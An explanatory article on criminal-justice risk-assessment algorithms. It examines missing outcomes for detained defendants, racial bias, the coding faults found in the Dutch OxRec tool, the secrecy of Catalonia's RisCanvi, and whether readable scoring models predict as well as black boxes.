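If a judge releases 50 of 100 defendants with identical inputs, and 10 of those 50 are arrested again, a tool fitted to these outcomes gives a risk of 20 per cent. But the judge may have detained the other 50 because of something the data lack, such as a threat made in court. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of the detained defendants would have been arrested again, to 60 per cent, if all of them would have. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved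 Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring information that only the judge had makes both the predictions and the tests of them unreliable. The Bernalillo figures have this limitation too, because Severson and Ferguson could count new arrests only for defendants who spent some time out of custody.

In 2017, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed a partial solution to the problem, called contraction. It relies on courts assigning cases almost at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar people. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. The algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If eight of those ten failed to appear, detaining all ten would leave 80 people released and ten failures, two fewer than under the strict judge. Every outcome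 in the comparison is known. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises the results on bail data as showing that algorithms could do better than some judges. The method cannot assess people whom even the lenient judge detained.

A developer who needs a score for everybody has to make an assumption about the missing outcomes. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, tested five on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020, training models to predict failure to appear:

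| Treatment of detained people | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|
| Keep the recorded outcome | They would have appeared if free |
| Count them all as failures | The judge was right to expect non-appearance |
| Leave them out | They resemble the people judges released |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released people who resemble them | The data contain everything that influenced the judge |
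| Copy the outcomes of similar released people | The measure of similarity is sound |

Keeping the recorded outcome is the oddest of the five choices, though it sounds neutral. People in custody almost always appear in court, so the model treats the traits that led judges to detain them as signs that a defendant will appear.

The treatment of missing outcomes changed the predictions more than the choice between logistic regression, random forest and boosted trees. It also changed the explanation. In the boosted trees, the leading offence and the type of attorney were among the three most important inputs under all five treatments. But only nine inputs made the top 15 every time, and another twelve appeared under three treatments or fewer. A defendant could therefore receive a faithful list of the most important inputs that would have looked different if the developer had made a different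 untestable assumption. Steging and Zbiegień point out that defendants can't readily challenge an invented outcome, because nobody can show what would have happened.

### Splitting a racial gap by input

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes in 567,687 New York City bail cases. They compared 265 judges' release rates with the rates of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the defendants each judge released, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This let them compare Black and white defendants with the same "misconduct potential" (the same outcome if released).

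A conventional model with 12 inputs, none of them race, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher on average than white defendants with the same potential. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, the gap splits exactly:

gap = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + …

β is an input's weight, and Γ is how much more common or larger that input is among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same potential. In an invented example, if an earlier felony conviction were 8 percentage points more common and added 0.10 to the score, it would contribute 0.008 to the gap. In the real data, nearly every input widened the gap. One person's list of contributions can't show this, because it contains the weights but doesn't compare groups.

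Arnold and colleagues then removed the gap by subtracting Γ from each Black defendant's inputs. Together with the correction for missing outcomes, this reduced the model's mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) by 12.1 per cent. The improvement came from the correction for missing outcomes, and removing the gap barely reduced accuracy. But the adjustment makes the explanation stranger, because with the invented numbers above, a Black defendant with one felony conviction would be counted as having 0.92 of a conviction. Misconduct still includes new arrests, so the adjustment cannot remove any bias in whom the police arrest.

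### Records from before a change

Training data also go out of date. If a court starts sending text reminders and missed court dates fall from 20 in 100 to 12 in 100, a tool fitted to the older cases will keep predicting 20. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, give the example of new diversion programmes, which can reduce some defendants' risk without changing their scores. They recommend regular audits in every jurisdiction that uses a tool, and note that California requires one every three years for pretrial tools.

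HART came into use in 2016 but was trained on custody events from 2012 and earlier, and OxRec's developers used Swedish data, so both tools needed testing on recent local cases. But recalibrating the probabilities doesn't update the inputs. If a state legalises cannabis, police stop making new arrests for possession, but many people will still have old possession arrests on their records.

### Accuracy against a doubtful yardstick

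If arrests measure offending badly, a tool's accuracy in predicting arrests is a poor measure of how well it predicts offending. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) address the common claim that making a tool fairer makes it less accurate. They argue that when the recorded outcome is biased, predicting it less accurately may not be a real loss. In the town example, a tool that gave northerners and southerners the same average score would predict arrests less well, but it would better reflect the equal offending in the two halves.

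Their experiment on the Broward County data is less convincing. Forcing the model to mark Black and other defendants as high risk at similar rates cut its accuracy by about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for others. However, the model was predicting whether COMPAS had rated the person high risk, so the loss mostly measures disagreement with COMPAS. When they used reoffending records instead, one type of error among Black defendants fell from 63 cases to 2 and the other rose from 107 to 250. The article is inconsistent about which type is which, but the total rose from 170 to 252. Nobody has data on actual offending, so it is unknown whether the fairer model predicted it better. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that adjusting for biased arrests without knowing how arrests relate to offending could make the bias worse.

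Defenders of risk tools reply that judges rely on the same records. A judge without a score still reads about earlier arrests and the officer's booking charges, and sees outcomes only for the people they release. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct.

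This is a good answer to anyone who thinks abolishing the score would remove the bias. It may even favour the tool, since Arnold and colleagues could measure a model's racial gap and subtract it, which is hard to do with a judge. But it doesn't excuse a poor explanation. A judge who hears that a booking charge looks inflated can discount it, while the tool counts it in full. If the judge consults both the record and the score, the same doubtful arrest may count twice.

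### What a reviewer should ask about the data

Moore and colleagues argue that defendants and their lawyers need to know what data a system used and where the data came from. In practice, a reviewer could ask for the following:

| Subject | What to request |
|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | The exact event (arrest, charge or conviction), the offences included and the follow-up period |
| Origin | The places, agencies and years that the records cover, and any major change in law or policing since |
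| Missing outcomes | How many people were in custody during the follow-up, how the developer treated them, and how the scores change under another assumption |
| Unproven allegations | Every input or local rule that uses an arrest or charge without a conviction, and what happens to the score if the case collapses |
| Arrest rates | The share of known offences that lead to an arrest, by area and type of offence |
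| Local test | Recent results from the jurisdiction, by race and sex |
| Similar cases | How many people in the training data had a record like the defendant's |

An agency can answer most of these questions without revealing a formula, so trade secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving them blank. The arrest rates are the hardest to supply, and even good figures will omit unreported crimes. If an agency cannot say how it counted people in custody, a court cannot know whether the tool treated them as reliable, treated them as failures, or left them out.

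The answers should also change the wording of the report to the judge. Moore and colleagues want tools to specify "how much risk, and risk of what", partly because mock jurors greatly overestimate the probability behind a label such as "high risk". For Daniel, the report can accurately state that 19 per cent of released defendants with his pair of scores were arrested again before their cases closed. The records do not support describing this as "a 19 per cent risk of reoffending".

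## Checking that the published formula is the one being run

The checks described so far assume that the score in the file came from the formula under discussion. The Dutch probation service began using OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, in 2018. Anyone could read the formula in a scientific journal, but for about seven years the service's own software calculated something different. The faults came to light in 2025, when the Inspectorate of Justice and Security read the code while preparing its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026).

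### A public formula

Probation staff had to complete OxRec for every suspect or convicted person they advised on, and did so more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The advice goes to prosecutors and judges. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), some of the people assessed are in jail awaiting trial, and judges use the reports in decisions on sentence and early release.

The officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on facts such as age, earlier violence, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse. The program then shows the probability of reoffending within one and two years, for any offence and for violence. For any offence, a two-year risk below 30 per cent is low, 30 to 49 per cent is medium, and 50 per cent or more is high. For violence, the medium band starts at 10 per cent and the high band at 30.

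Each answer has a weight, and the program adds the weights up. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, who tested the tool on Dutch records, published the formula that turns the sum into a probability. For any new offence, it is:

risk = 1 − S^exp(k × (sum of weights − 0.0392))

S is the share of people expected not to reoffend when the inner bracket equals zero, and k scales the weights. The 0.0392 stands in for an input that the Dutch version leaves out. The two-year values are:

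| | S | k | Risk when the bracket is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detained** | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | 55.5% |
| **Not detained** | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | 43.9% |

A lawyer who had the weights and the answers could work out the score with a calculator. The Inspectorate concluded that the probation service was transparent about its risk tools, because the formula was public and fairly simple, and every advice report stated that staff had used OxRec and gave the resulting percentage. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry on a government website, adds that the results go to the client as well as to the prosecutor and judge. The Inspectorate's main reservation was that staff could not see the weights in their own software, so they could not tell which facts had raised a score.

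### Three faults in the code

The most serious fault was that the program applied the formula for detained people to people who were not detained, and the other formula to people who were. It therefore overstated the risk of the first group and understated the risk of the second.

The program also had the wrong weight for drug misuse in the calculation for any new offence. The published weight is 0.571, but the code contained 0.512.

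Take an invented prisoner who has served a year and misuses drugs, and whose other weights sum to −0.70. With the published drug weight, the sum is −0.129 and the bracket is −0.168. Multiplying by 0.8604 gives −0.145, and exp(−0.145) is 0.865. The risk is 1 − 0.4450^0.865, or 50.4 per cent. The faults change it as follows:

| Calculation | Two-year risk | Band |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 50.4% | High |
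| Wrong drug weight only | 48.6% | Medium |
| Swapped formula only | 39.8% | Medium |
| Both faults | 38.4% | Medium |

The wrong weight changes the result by at most about 1.9 percentage points, so it matters only for scores near the edge of a band. The swap lowered this prisoner's score by more than ten points. For somebody with the same sum who was not detained, the program would have given a risk of 48.6 per cent instead of 39.8. These figures use the same sum throughout, although the published formula for people who are not detained leaves out the length of detention.

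The third fault partly hid the first. The program treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained, but because of the swap it then gave them the detained formula, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would have given everyone with a short detention the wrong formula. That could be a large group, since 76 per cent of the prisoners in the Dutch test data had served less than six months.

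An explanation based on the published formula would have been wrong for everyone these faults affected, because its contributions would have added up exactly to a score that the program never produced.

### How often the band was wrong

To measure the effect, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once with the correct formulas and weights and once the way the probation service's program did, and compared the resulting bands.

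| Band given by the program | Any offence | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The program's score for any offence understated the risk in 75 per cent of combinations, by 4.9 points on average. Where it overstated the risk, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. The violence scores were less affected because the two violence formulas are more alike, but all 97 published rulings in which the Inspectorate found an OxRec estimate cited the score for any offence.

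These percentages give every possible combination equal weight, although some are more common among real clients than others. The Inspectorate said that a correct calculation would usually have given a higher risk. That holds for the combinations, but it may not hold for the people the service assessed. The Dutch test data from 2011 and 2012 covered 6,329 people who were not in prison and 1,962 prisoners who had served six months or more. The swap would have raised the scores of the first group and lowered those of the second, so about three times as many people would have had their risk overstated as understated.

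The 21 per cent also includes the effect of two inputs that the Dutch version leaves out, so repairing the code would not have removed all of it. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), instead gave the share of wrong assessments as about a quarter and applied that to the service's recommendations. A defence lawyer should quote the report's 21 per cent, but should not present it as the chance that a particular client's band was wrong.

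### Weights from Swedish prisons

Even a perfect copy of the formula would have had weaknesses. Its weights come from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applied the formula to Dutch prisoners, to convicted people who were not detained and to suspects awaiting trial.

When Fazel and colleagues first ran the tool on Dutch data, it predicted far too much reoffending. In Sweden 59 per cent of released prisoners had reoffended within two years, against 44 per cent in the Netherlands. The researchers changed S and added the multiplier k, but kept the relative sizes of the Swedish weights. The Dutch AUC for violence was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in the original Swedish study. A figure of 0.68 is "limited" under the Inspectorate's grading scheme, but would be "good" under the scheme used in Bernalillo County.

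That AUC also describes the published formula. The researchers calculated the scores themselves from research data, so their study could not have detected a fault in the probation service's program. The Inspectorate gives no AUC for the scores that judges saw.

The Dutch definitions differ from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 inputs. In Sweden, a person counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch service also counts volunteering and looking after one's children. The weight for employment measures the link between paid work and reoffending in Sweden, and there is no particular reason to expect the same weight to fit Dutch volunteers.

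The two missing inputs are migration background and severe mental illness. The service left out migration because the Dutch constitution forbids treating people differently by ethnicity. The formula instead gives everyone 30.75 per cent of the migration weight, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. The weight is −0.1275, and 0.3075 × −0.1275 gives the −0.0392 in the formula. The negative weight means that being a migrant slightly lowered the predicted risk of any new offence in the original model. Compared with that model, the Dutch version overstates a migrant's risk by up to about three points and understates everyone else's by about one. This result is awkward because the change was meant to prevent discrimination, but asking about people's origins would have been harder to defend.

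The formula assumes that nobody has a severe mental illness such as psychosis. The Dutch records did not include it, and only 3 per cent of the Swedish prisoners had it, so setting it to zero made little difference to a test on thousands of people. But a person who is ill gets a score that is too low, and the officer has no way to enter the illness. Fazel and colleagues list this omission only for the violence formulas, so the score for reoffending in general, violent or not, may be unaffected.

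The Inspectorate accepts that there can be good reasons to drop an input, but objects to how the service did it. The weights depend on one another, so removing one input means re-estimating the weights of all the others. The service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018.

### What the developers and the service replied

The Oxford developers did not write the Dutch program, and their published replies predate the discovery of its faults. Fazel and colleagues argued in 2019 that the Swedish weights did not need replacing, because the adjusted formula predicted the right number of offences overall. They acknowledged that the differing definitions might have made the tool less accurate, and recommended more precise definitions for everyday use. This is a reasonable defence of the formula for groups, but it doesn't address the objection about individuals whose illness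 the tool doesn't take into account.

A dispute in 2020 shows how little outsiders could learn from the publications. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* reports that the law professor Gijs van Dijck examined the research behind the tool and concluded that it had wide margins of error and might disadvantage people of particular origins. He recommended suspending its use. The probation service replied, in a response Fazel co-wrote, that a person's neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. Neither side mentioned the swap, which by then had been in the program for about two years and could change a score by ten points.

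The Inspectorate later used the service's reply against it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, which an agency may use only under strict conditions. One condition is that the input must substantially improve the tool, which the service will struggle to show if neighbourhood hardly matters. The service had taken no steps to measure or reduce discrimination in the five years after Van Dijck's article.

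The Inspectorate told the probation service's leaders about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swap that autumn and suspended the tool on 12 February 2026, when the report came out. The government said in *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the responsible state secretary, that suspending the tool earlier would not have been responsible because staff needed new working arrangements. That may justify delaying the tool's withdrawal, but it is a poor reason to issue scores from the swapped formulas in the meantime without warning the courts.

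In its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid promises a full check of the software before OxRec returns, but gives no date for correcting the six-month rule. While the tool is suspended, officers assess risk without it, and a colleague reviews the advice. The Algorithm Register listed OxRec as "in development" in February 2026, with a new validation under way, and the government expected to report to parliament on progress in the autumn. The service disputes that OxRec counts as AI under European law, a question that Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) examine at length in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, but an arithmetic error needs correcting whether or not the law applies.

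The government says nobody can now establish whether the faults changed any advice, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed. When asked in Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie*, whether it knew of anyone whom a court had demonstrably punished too harshly because of the estimates, it answered no. That is weak reassurance when nobody has traced the affected cases. Even if the judgements cannot be recovered, it should be possible to recalculate the scores. If the service still has the answers officers entered, as the Inspectorate's suggestion about retraining implies, it could run them through the correct formula and identify everyone whose band changes. Those people could then ask a court whether the difference mattered.

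### A wrong answer in a working program

A program with no faults can also give a wrong score if somebody enters a wrong fact. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported the best-known example in 2017. Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, was refused parole in 2016 after COMPAS gave him a high score. He found that one answer on his assessment was wrong. Because the weights were secret, he could not show how much the answer mattered, and he failed to get it corrected. The parole board released him the following year, but his score had not changed, and he had to argue for parole in spite of it instead of disproving it.

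Rodriguez could see his answers but not the formula. An OxRec client was in nearly the opposite position, with a public formula and a report that gave the results. To recalculate a score, either of them needed both the answers and the formula, and the OxRec client would also have needed a program that followed the formula.

Simple points scales can go wrong too. PATTERN, which American federal prisons introduced in 2019, adds up points for facts such as age and criminal history. People in its minimum and low bands can generally use credits earned on prison programmes to leave prison earlier. A review for the Justice Department in 2021 found scoring errors in the version then in use, and the department adopted a corrected one. In January 2022 the broadcaster NPR reported that about 14,000 federal prisoners had been put in the wrong risk category.

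When staff can see the points for each answer, they at least have a chance to notice a mistake. The Inspectorate also examined three points scales that the Dutch service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It found no faults in their code, and officers using them can see the points. However, the software doesn't calculate the combined result that the manuals call for when an officer uses more than one scale, so officers may combine the results incorrectly.

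### Checks on the running software

The easiest check is for a tester to invent a person, work out their score from the published study, enter the same answers into the live program and compare the results. For OxRec, two invented people would have been enough to expose the swap, one detained for a year and one not detained at all. A tester who tried only a prisoner with a three-month sentence would have found nothing wrong, because the two faults cancelled out in that case.

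To find a wrong weight, the tester has to change one answer at a time. Running one starting person and a variant for each possible answer through all four OxRec formulas would take roughly a hundred cases. The starting person should have a middling risk. If their risk were 5 per cent, the wrong drug weight would change the result by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and a program that shows whole percentages would usually hide the difference. At 50 per cent, the change would be nearly two percentage points. The expected results must come from the publication, since an agency's own design documents may contain the same mistake as its code.

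An independent reviewer should also compare the code with the publication line by line. This would catch the six-month rule, which test cases could miss, and it takes little time for a formula with 13 inputs. The Inspectorate found that there were too few software tests to detect the faults, and it recommends verifying the program again after every change. This matters even when the change is a correction, because correcting only the swap would be dangerous.

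OxRec also shows why the file for an appeal must include the tool's version and the answers entered. Two people with identical answers could have received different scores if one was assessed in the summer of 2025 and the other in the winter, because the service corrected the swap in between. The Inspectorate used the service's version history to establish that the faults dated from 2018. If an agency kept the same kind of record with each person's score, it could find and notify everyone affected by a fault.

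The person assessed should see every answer, in words they can check, before the report goes to court, and should be able to get wrong ones corrected. Testing the software would not have helped Rodriguez, because a program can process a false answer exactly as designed. If the report showed, beside a disputed answer, the risk band that the corrected answer would give, the court could see whether the correction changes the band.

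Agencies should also compare the scores they issued with what happened afterwards, separately for groups such as detained and non-detained people. With enough cases, this would have revealed the swap, because predicted reoffending would have been too high in one group and too low in the other. A validation that recalculates every score from the published formula, as the 2019 study did, cannot detect the swap. But comparing scores with two-year outcomes means waiting two years, whereas a tester could have found the swap in an afternoon, before the first report went to a judge.

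## Deciding whether a readable model could do the same job

A tester can check OxRec's formula by hand, but not HART's 4.2 million decision points. People usually justify a model of HART's size by saying that it predicts better, and that people must accept a partial explanation to get that accuracy. This justification fails if a readable model predicts just as well. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes rests partly on the claim that readable models usually predict just as well, and so does the case for a legal right to a readable model.

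### Two inputs, three rules and a points scale

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a test on 7,214 defendants from Broward County. Their logistic regression used only age and the number of earlier convictions, and it correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in 66.8 per cent of cases. COMPAS was right in 65.4 per cent, and a more complex model with seven inputs in 65.2 per cent. None of these results is impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55 per cent of the time.

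At about the same time, Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best short list of rules. For Broward County, it found a list of three rules, which predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its accuracy was close to that of COMPAS, much as Sun and Shen later found for a rule list.

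Daniel is 21, with one conviction and one pending charge. The list predicts an arrest if it counts the pending charge as an earlier offence, because that gives him two, and no arrest if it counts only convictions. His lawyer could see within a minute that his result depends on how the list defines "offence".

Rudin's group also built points scales in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015), using a method called SLIM that searches for a small set of whole-number points. They reported that for many purposes these scales were as accurate as the best black boxes. Older methods of growing a single decision tree did worse because the researchers could not tune them to different balances between missed reoffenders and false alarms. Poor results from one type of readable model are therefore weak evidence against other types.

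Matching COMPAS might only show that COMPAS is weak, and Zeng and colleagues did not compare their scales with any tool in use. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, did both comparisons. They predicted six types of reoffending over six months and two years, using records from Broward County and Kentucky. The table gives the difference in AUC between the best readable model and the best of the others, where one point is 0.01:

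| Data | Records | Two-year predictions | Six-month predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 1,956 | 0.3 to 1.7 points | 0.2 to 2.6 points |
| Kentucky | about 250,000 | 0.7 to 0.9 points | 0.4 to 1.5 points |

A difference of 0.9 points means ordering nine more pairs of people correctly out of every 1,000. The best readable models also beat COMPAS and the PSA. But models fitted in one of the two places did worse in the other, so an agency can't assume that a good model from elsewhere will do as well locally.

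These results depend on what counts as "readable". The models that did best in Broward County were additive, like the GAMs described earlier, and a reader needs a set of graphs to follow them. The one-page points scales did worse than the other readable models in Kentucky, and for general reoffending over two years they came 0.3 points behind the PSA. Researchers also disagree about which models are readable. Wang and colleagues classed one type of regression as a black box because, although it drops weak inputs, it still kept too many in Kentucky. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022), which used parole data from Georgia, counts LASSO, a method of the same family, as readable. In that study, LASSO did better than a neural network but worse than boosted trees. An agency that claims to have tried a readable model should say which kind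 it tried and how many inputs the model kept.

### RisCanvi, a simple model that prisoners cannot read

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. In its full version, staff record 43 facts about a prisoner, such as age at first offence, drug misuse and family support, and the software rates the risk of each of five outcomes as low, medium or high. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan justice department, shows that the calculations are simple. The software scores three of the outcomes using points that experts chose in 2010, and the other two, including general reoffending, using logistic regression.

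The audit prints the points for one screening version, which predicts violence inside prison:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Already convicted, rather than awaiting trial | −3 |
| History of violence | 3 |
| Behaviour problems in prison | 3 |
| Drug or alcohol problems | 3 |
| Lack of money | 2 |

The cut-off for high risk is 5. A convicted prisoner with a history of violence and no money scores 2, which is low. Someone awaiting trial with the same two facts scores 5, which is high. A lawyer who saw this table would ask why poverty counts and why awaiting trial adds three points.

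Prisoners do not normally get that chance. RisCanvi is a black box only because it is kept secret. According to infoLibre's *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso está listo para reinsertarse*, outsiders have had access only to the list of inputs, not to their weights. The code is not public either, and Dribia found that it had no documentation and that any change depended on one outside consultant.

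The algorithm's developer, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, told Euronews (2024) that it had changed substantially since 2015, the year that another audit firm, Eticas, analysed. The logistic regressions are newer, but the algorithm still used the 2010 points for violent reoffending when Dribia audited it.

Dribia put RisCanvi's AUC for general reoffending at 0.65. It recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a program that builds boosted trees, and showing staff how much each factor contributed to a prisoner's score. It estimated that, at the same false positive rate, the trees would identify 10 to 20 percentage points more of the people who went on to reoffend or cause an incident. But this compares a new complex model with an old simple one, and fresh data might have improved a simple model just as much.

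### The 2026 study

Singh and Castillo (2026) made the missing comparison in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They obtained records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on.

Singh and Castillo first had to establish who had reoffended, which is difficult because courts are slow. Someone released in 2012 may go back to prison in 2014 for a theft committed in 2009, and that isn't reoffending. Their program goes through a person's cases, skips any connected with the sentence just served, and looks for an offence committed within five years of release that sent the person back to prison. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked random samples and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the rules until the program's labels matched the official ones.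 The program then reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. This measure of reoffending leaves out arrests that didn't lead to prison, although the published outline of the rules also counts some preventive detention, apparently without waiting for a conviction.

Singh and Castillo split the data by year, which resembles real use more closely than a random split. They trained the models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, whose five-year follow-up ended in 2024. The training data included all 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014. Nobody released between 2015 and 2018 had completed five years by 2019, so none of them could yet count as a non-reoffender, and the researchers added only the 1,958 who had already reoffended. As a result, about 55 per cent of the training group were reoffenders, compared with 29 per cent of the test group.

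The readable model was an extended version of SLIM. It codes each of the 43 facts as 0, 0.5 or 1, multiplies each code by a whole number and adds up the results. The whole numbers cannot be negative and a higher code always means a worse answer, so finishing treatment or gaining a qualification can never raise a prisoner's score. Singh and Castillo put the same restriction on the boosted trees.

| Released in 2019 | RisCanvi as used now | Boosted trees | Scoring model |
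|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 46.6% | 43.0% |
| Share of all predictions that were right | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |

The scoring model identified 83.0 per cent of reoffenders and cleared 57.0 per cent of everyone else, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 70.0 per cent. With 1,881 people, chance could shift that figure by about two points, so the trees' lead of 0.7 points is negligible. The trees' false positive rates also varied more across groups defined by age, sex and nationality, with a largest gap of 11.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the scoring model.

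### More reoffenders found, more people wrongly marked

The improvement over RisCanvi is harder to judge. About 545 of the people released in 2019 reoffended. RisCanvi missed roughly 460 of them and the scoring model missed 93. Of the 1,336 or so who did not reoffend, RisCanvi wrongly marked about 69 and the scoring model about 574. Switching to the scoring model would identify about 367 more reoffenders but wrongly mark about 505 more people. Total errors would rise, which is why RisCanvi does better in the last row of the table. Balanced accuracy would still rise, because it gives equal weight to the accuracy rates for the two groups, and reoffenders are the smaller group.

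Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people flagged as high risk. Singh and Castillo cite reports of prosecutors who opposed release by quoting a high RisCanvi score that prison staff had already lowered. If a false positive can keep someone in prison, 505 more of them is a serious drawback.

Much of the difference may come from the cut-off, and relatively little from better weights. Dribia explains that RisCanvi's cut-offs keep false positives low but miss many reoffenders. El Periódico (2021) reported older figures that appear to count medium-risk ratings, as well as high-risk ones, as predictions of reoffending. Counted that way, RisCanvi caught 77 per cent of reoffenders and had a false positive rate of 42.7 per cent, much like the new scoring model. These figures are only suggestive because they describe earlier releases and perhaps another type of reoffending.

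Singh and Castillo do not report an AUC, which would have helped here because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. A balanced accuracy of 70 per cent normally implies an AUC of at least 0.70, and Dribia's figure for the current tool was 0.65 on different data, so some of the improvement is probably real. The cut-off matters much less when comparing the scoring model with the trees, since both had similar error rates on the same people. On this evidence, Dribia has a strong case for refitting the tool but a weak one for moving to a more complex model.

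### Seventy-eight models that predict almost equally well

More than one scoring model could do the job. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime. If L(h) is the error rate of model h, and h* is the best model, the set contains every h for which:

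L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε

Singh and Castillo set ε at 0.01, which allowed a model's error rate to be up to one percentage point higher than that of the best model their search had found. They then looked for models with small differences in error rates between groups, and collected 78. These are a sample, because listing every such model is not feasible.

The 78 models gave the inputs very different weights, yet they usually made the same prediction. Two models picked at random agreed about a random person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

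Models with similar error rates need not agree this often. If r models out of K are wrong about a person, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. If 14 of the 78 are wrong, 14 × 64 = 896 of the 3,003 possible pairs disagree, so 70 per cent agree. Singh and Castillo proved that average agreement is lowest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the population. If each of 78 models were wrong about 35 per cent of people and the errors were spread this evenly, two models would agree only 54 per cent of the time on average. The observed 91 per cent means that the models mostly made mistakes about the same people, so their agreement about someone does not guarantee that they are right.

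Singh and Castillo also leave open whether a model outside their sample that performs about as well could change a particular person's result. Earlier studies of the COMPAS data found more disagreement between models, and Singh and Castillo suggest that their restrictions on weights and group differences may have narrowed the choice of models. Even in Catalonia, the prediction for about 560 of the people released in 2019 would depend on which of the 78 models the prison service installed.

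### The same score for other reasons

People about whom all the models agree can still receive conflicting explanations. Suppose that two equally accurate models both mark a prisoner as high risk, with a cut-off of 10 (the numbers are invented):

| Fact about the prisoner | Points in model A | Points in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Young at first offence | 5 | 5 |
| Drug misuse | 6 | 1 |
| No plans for after release | 1 | 6 |
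| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

If the prison uses model A, it will tell the prisoner that drug misuse counted most towards the score. This describes the calculation exactly, and it is enough for correcting a false entry or repeating the calculation on appeal. But it doesn't show that drug misuse is what makes the prisoner likely to reoffend, because the data support model B just as well, and in model B drug misuse hardly matters.

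A prisoner who stops using drugs falls to 6 points under model A but only to 11 under model B. If the prison service refits its tool and moves from A to B, the prisoner is classed as high risk again despite having done what seemed advisable given the explanation. Singh and Castillo warn that an updated model may drop or give less weight to the inputs on which somebody has made progress, and they think prisons should not use RisCanvi to choose rehabilitation programmes at all.

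A readable model still has this problem, as does a list of contributions from a black box, but readable alternatives make it visible. A lawyer disputing the six points for drug misuse can produce model B and show that the tool would lose no accuracy by giving one point instead. The prison service would then have to defend the six points on grounds other than accuracy.

### Giving each person the lowest score

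Singh and Castillo propose settling disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour. Under their lowest-risk policy, each person receives their lowest score from any of the 78 models, so the tool predicts reoffending only when every model does. They appeal to *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should benefit the accused.

For the 2019 releases, the policy had a false positive rate of 27.8 per cent, compared with 43.0 per cent for the single scoring model. Its balanced accuracy was 70.6 per cent, and the largest gap in false positive rates between groups was half a percentage point. However, the share of reoffenders missed rose from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent. The policy wrongly marked about 203 fewer people than the single model and missed about 77 more reoffenders, though it still missed far fewer than RisCanvi does now.

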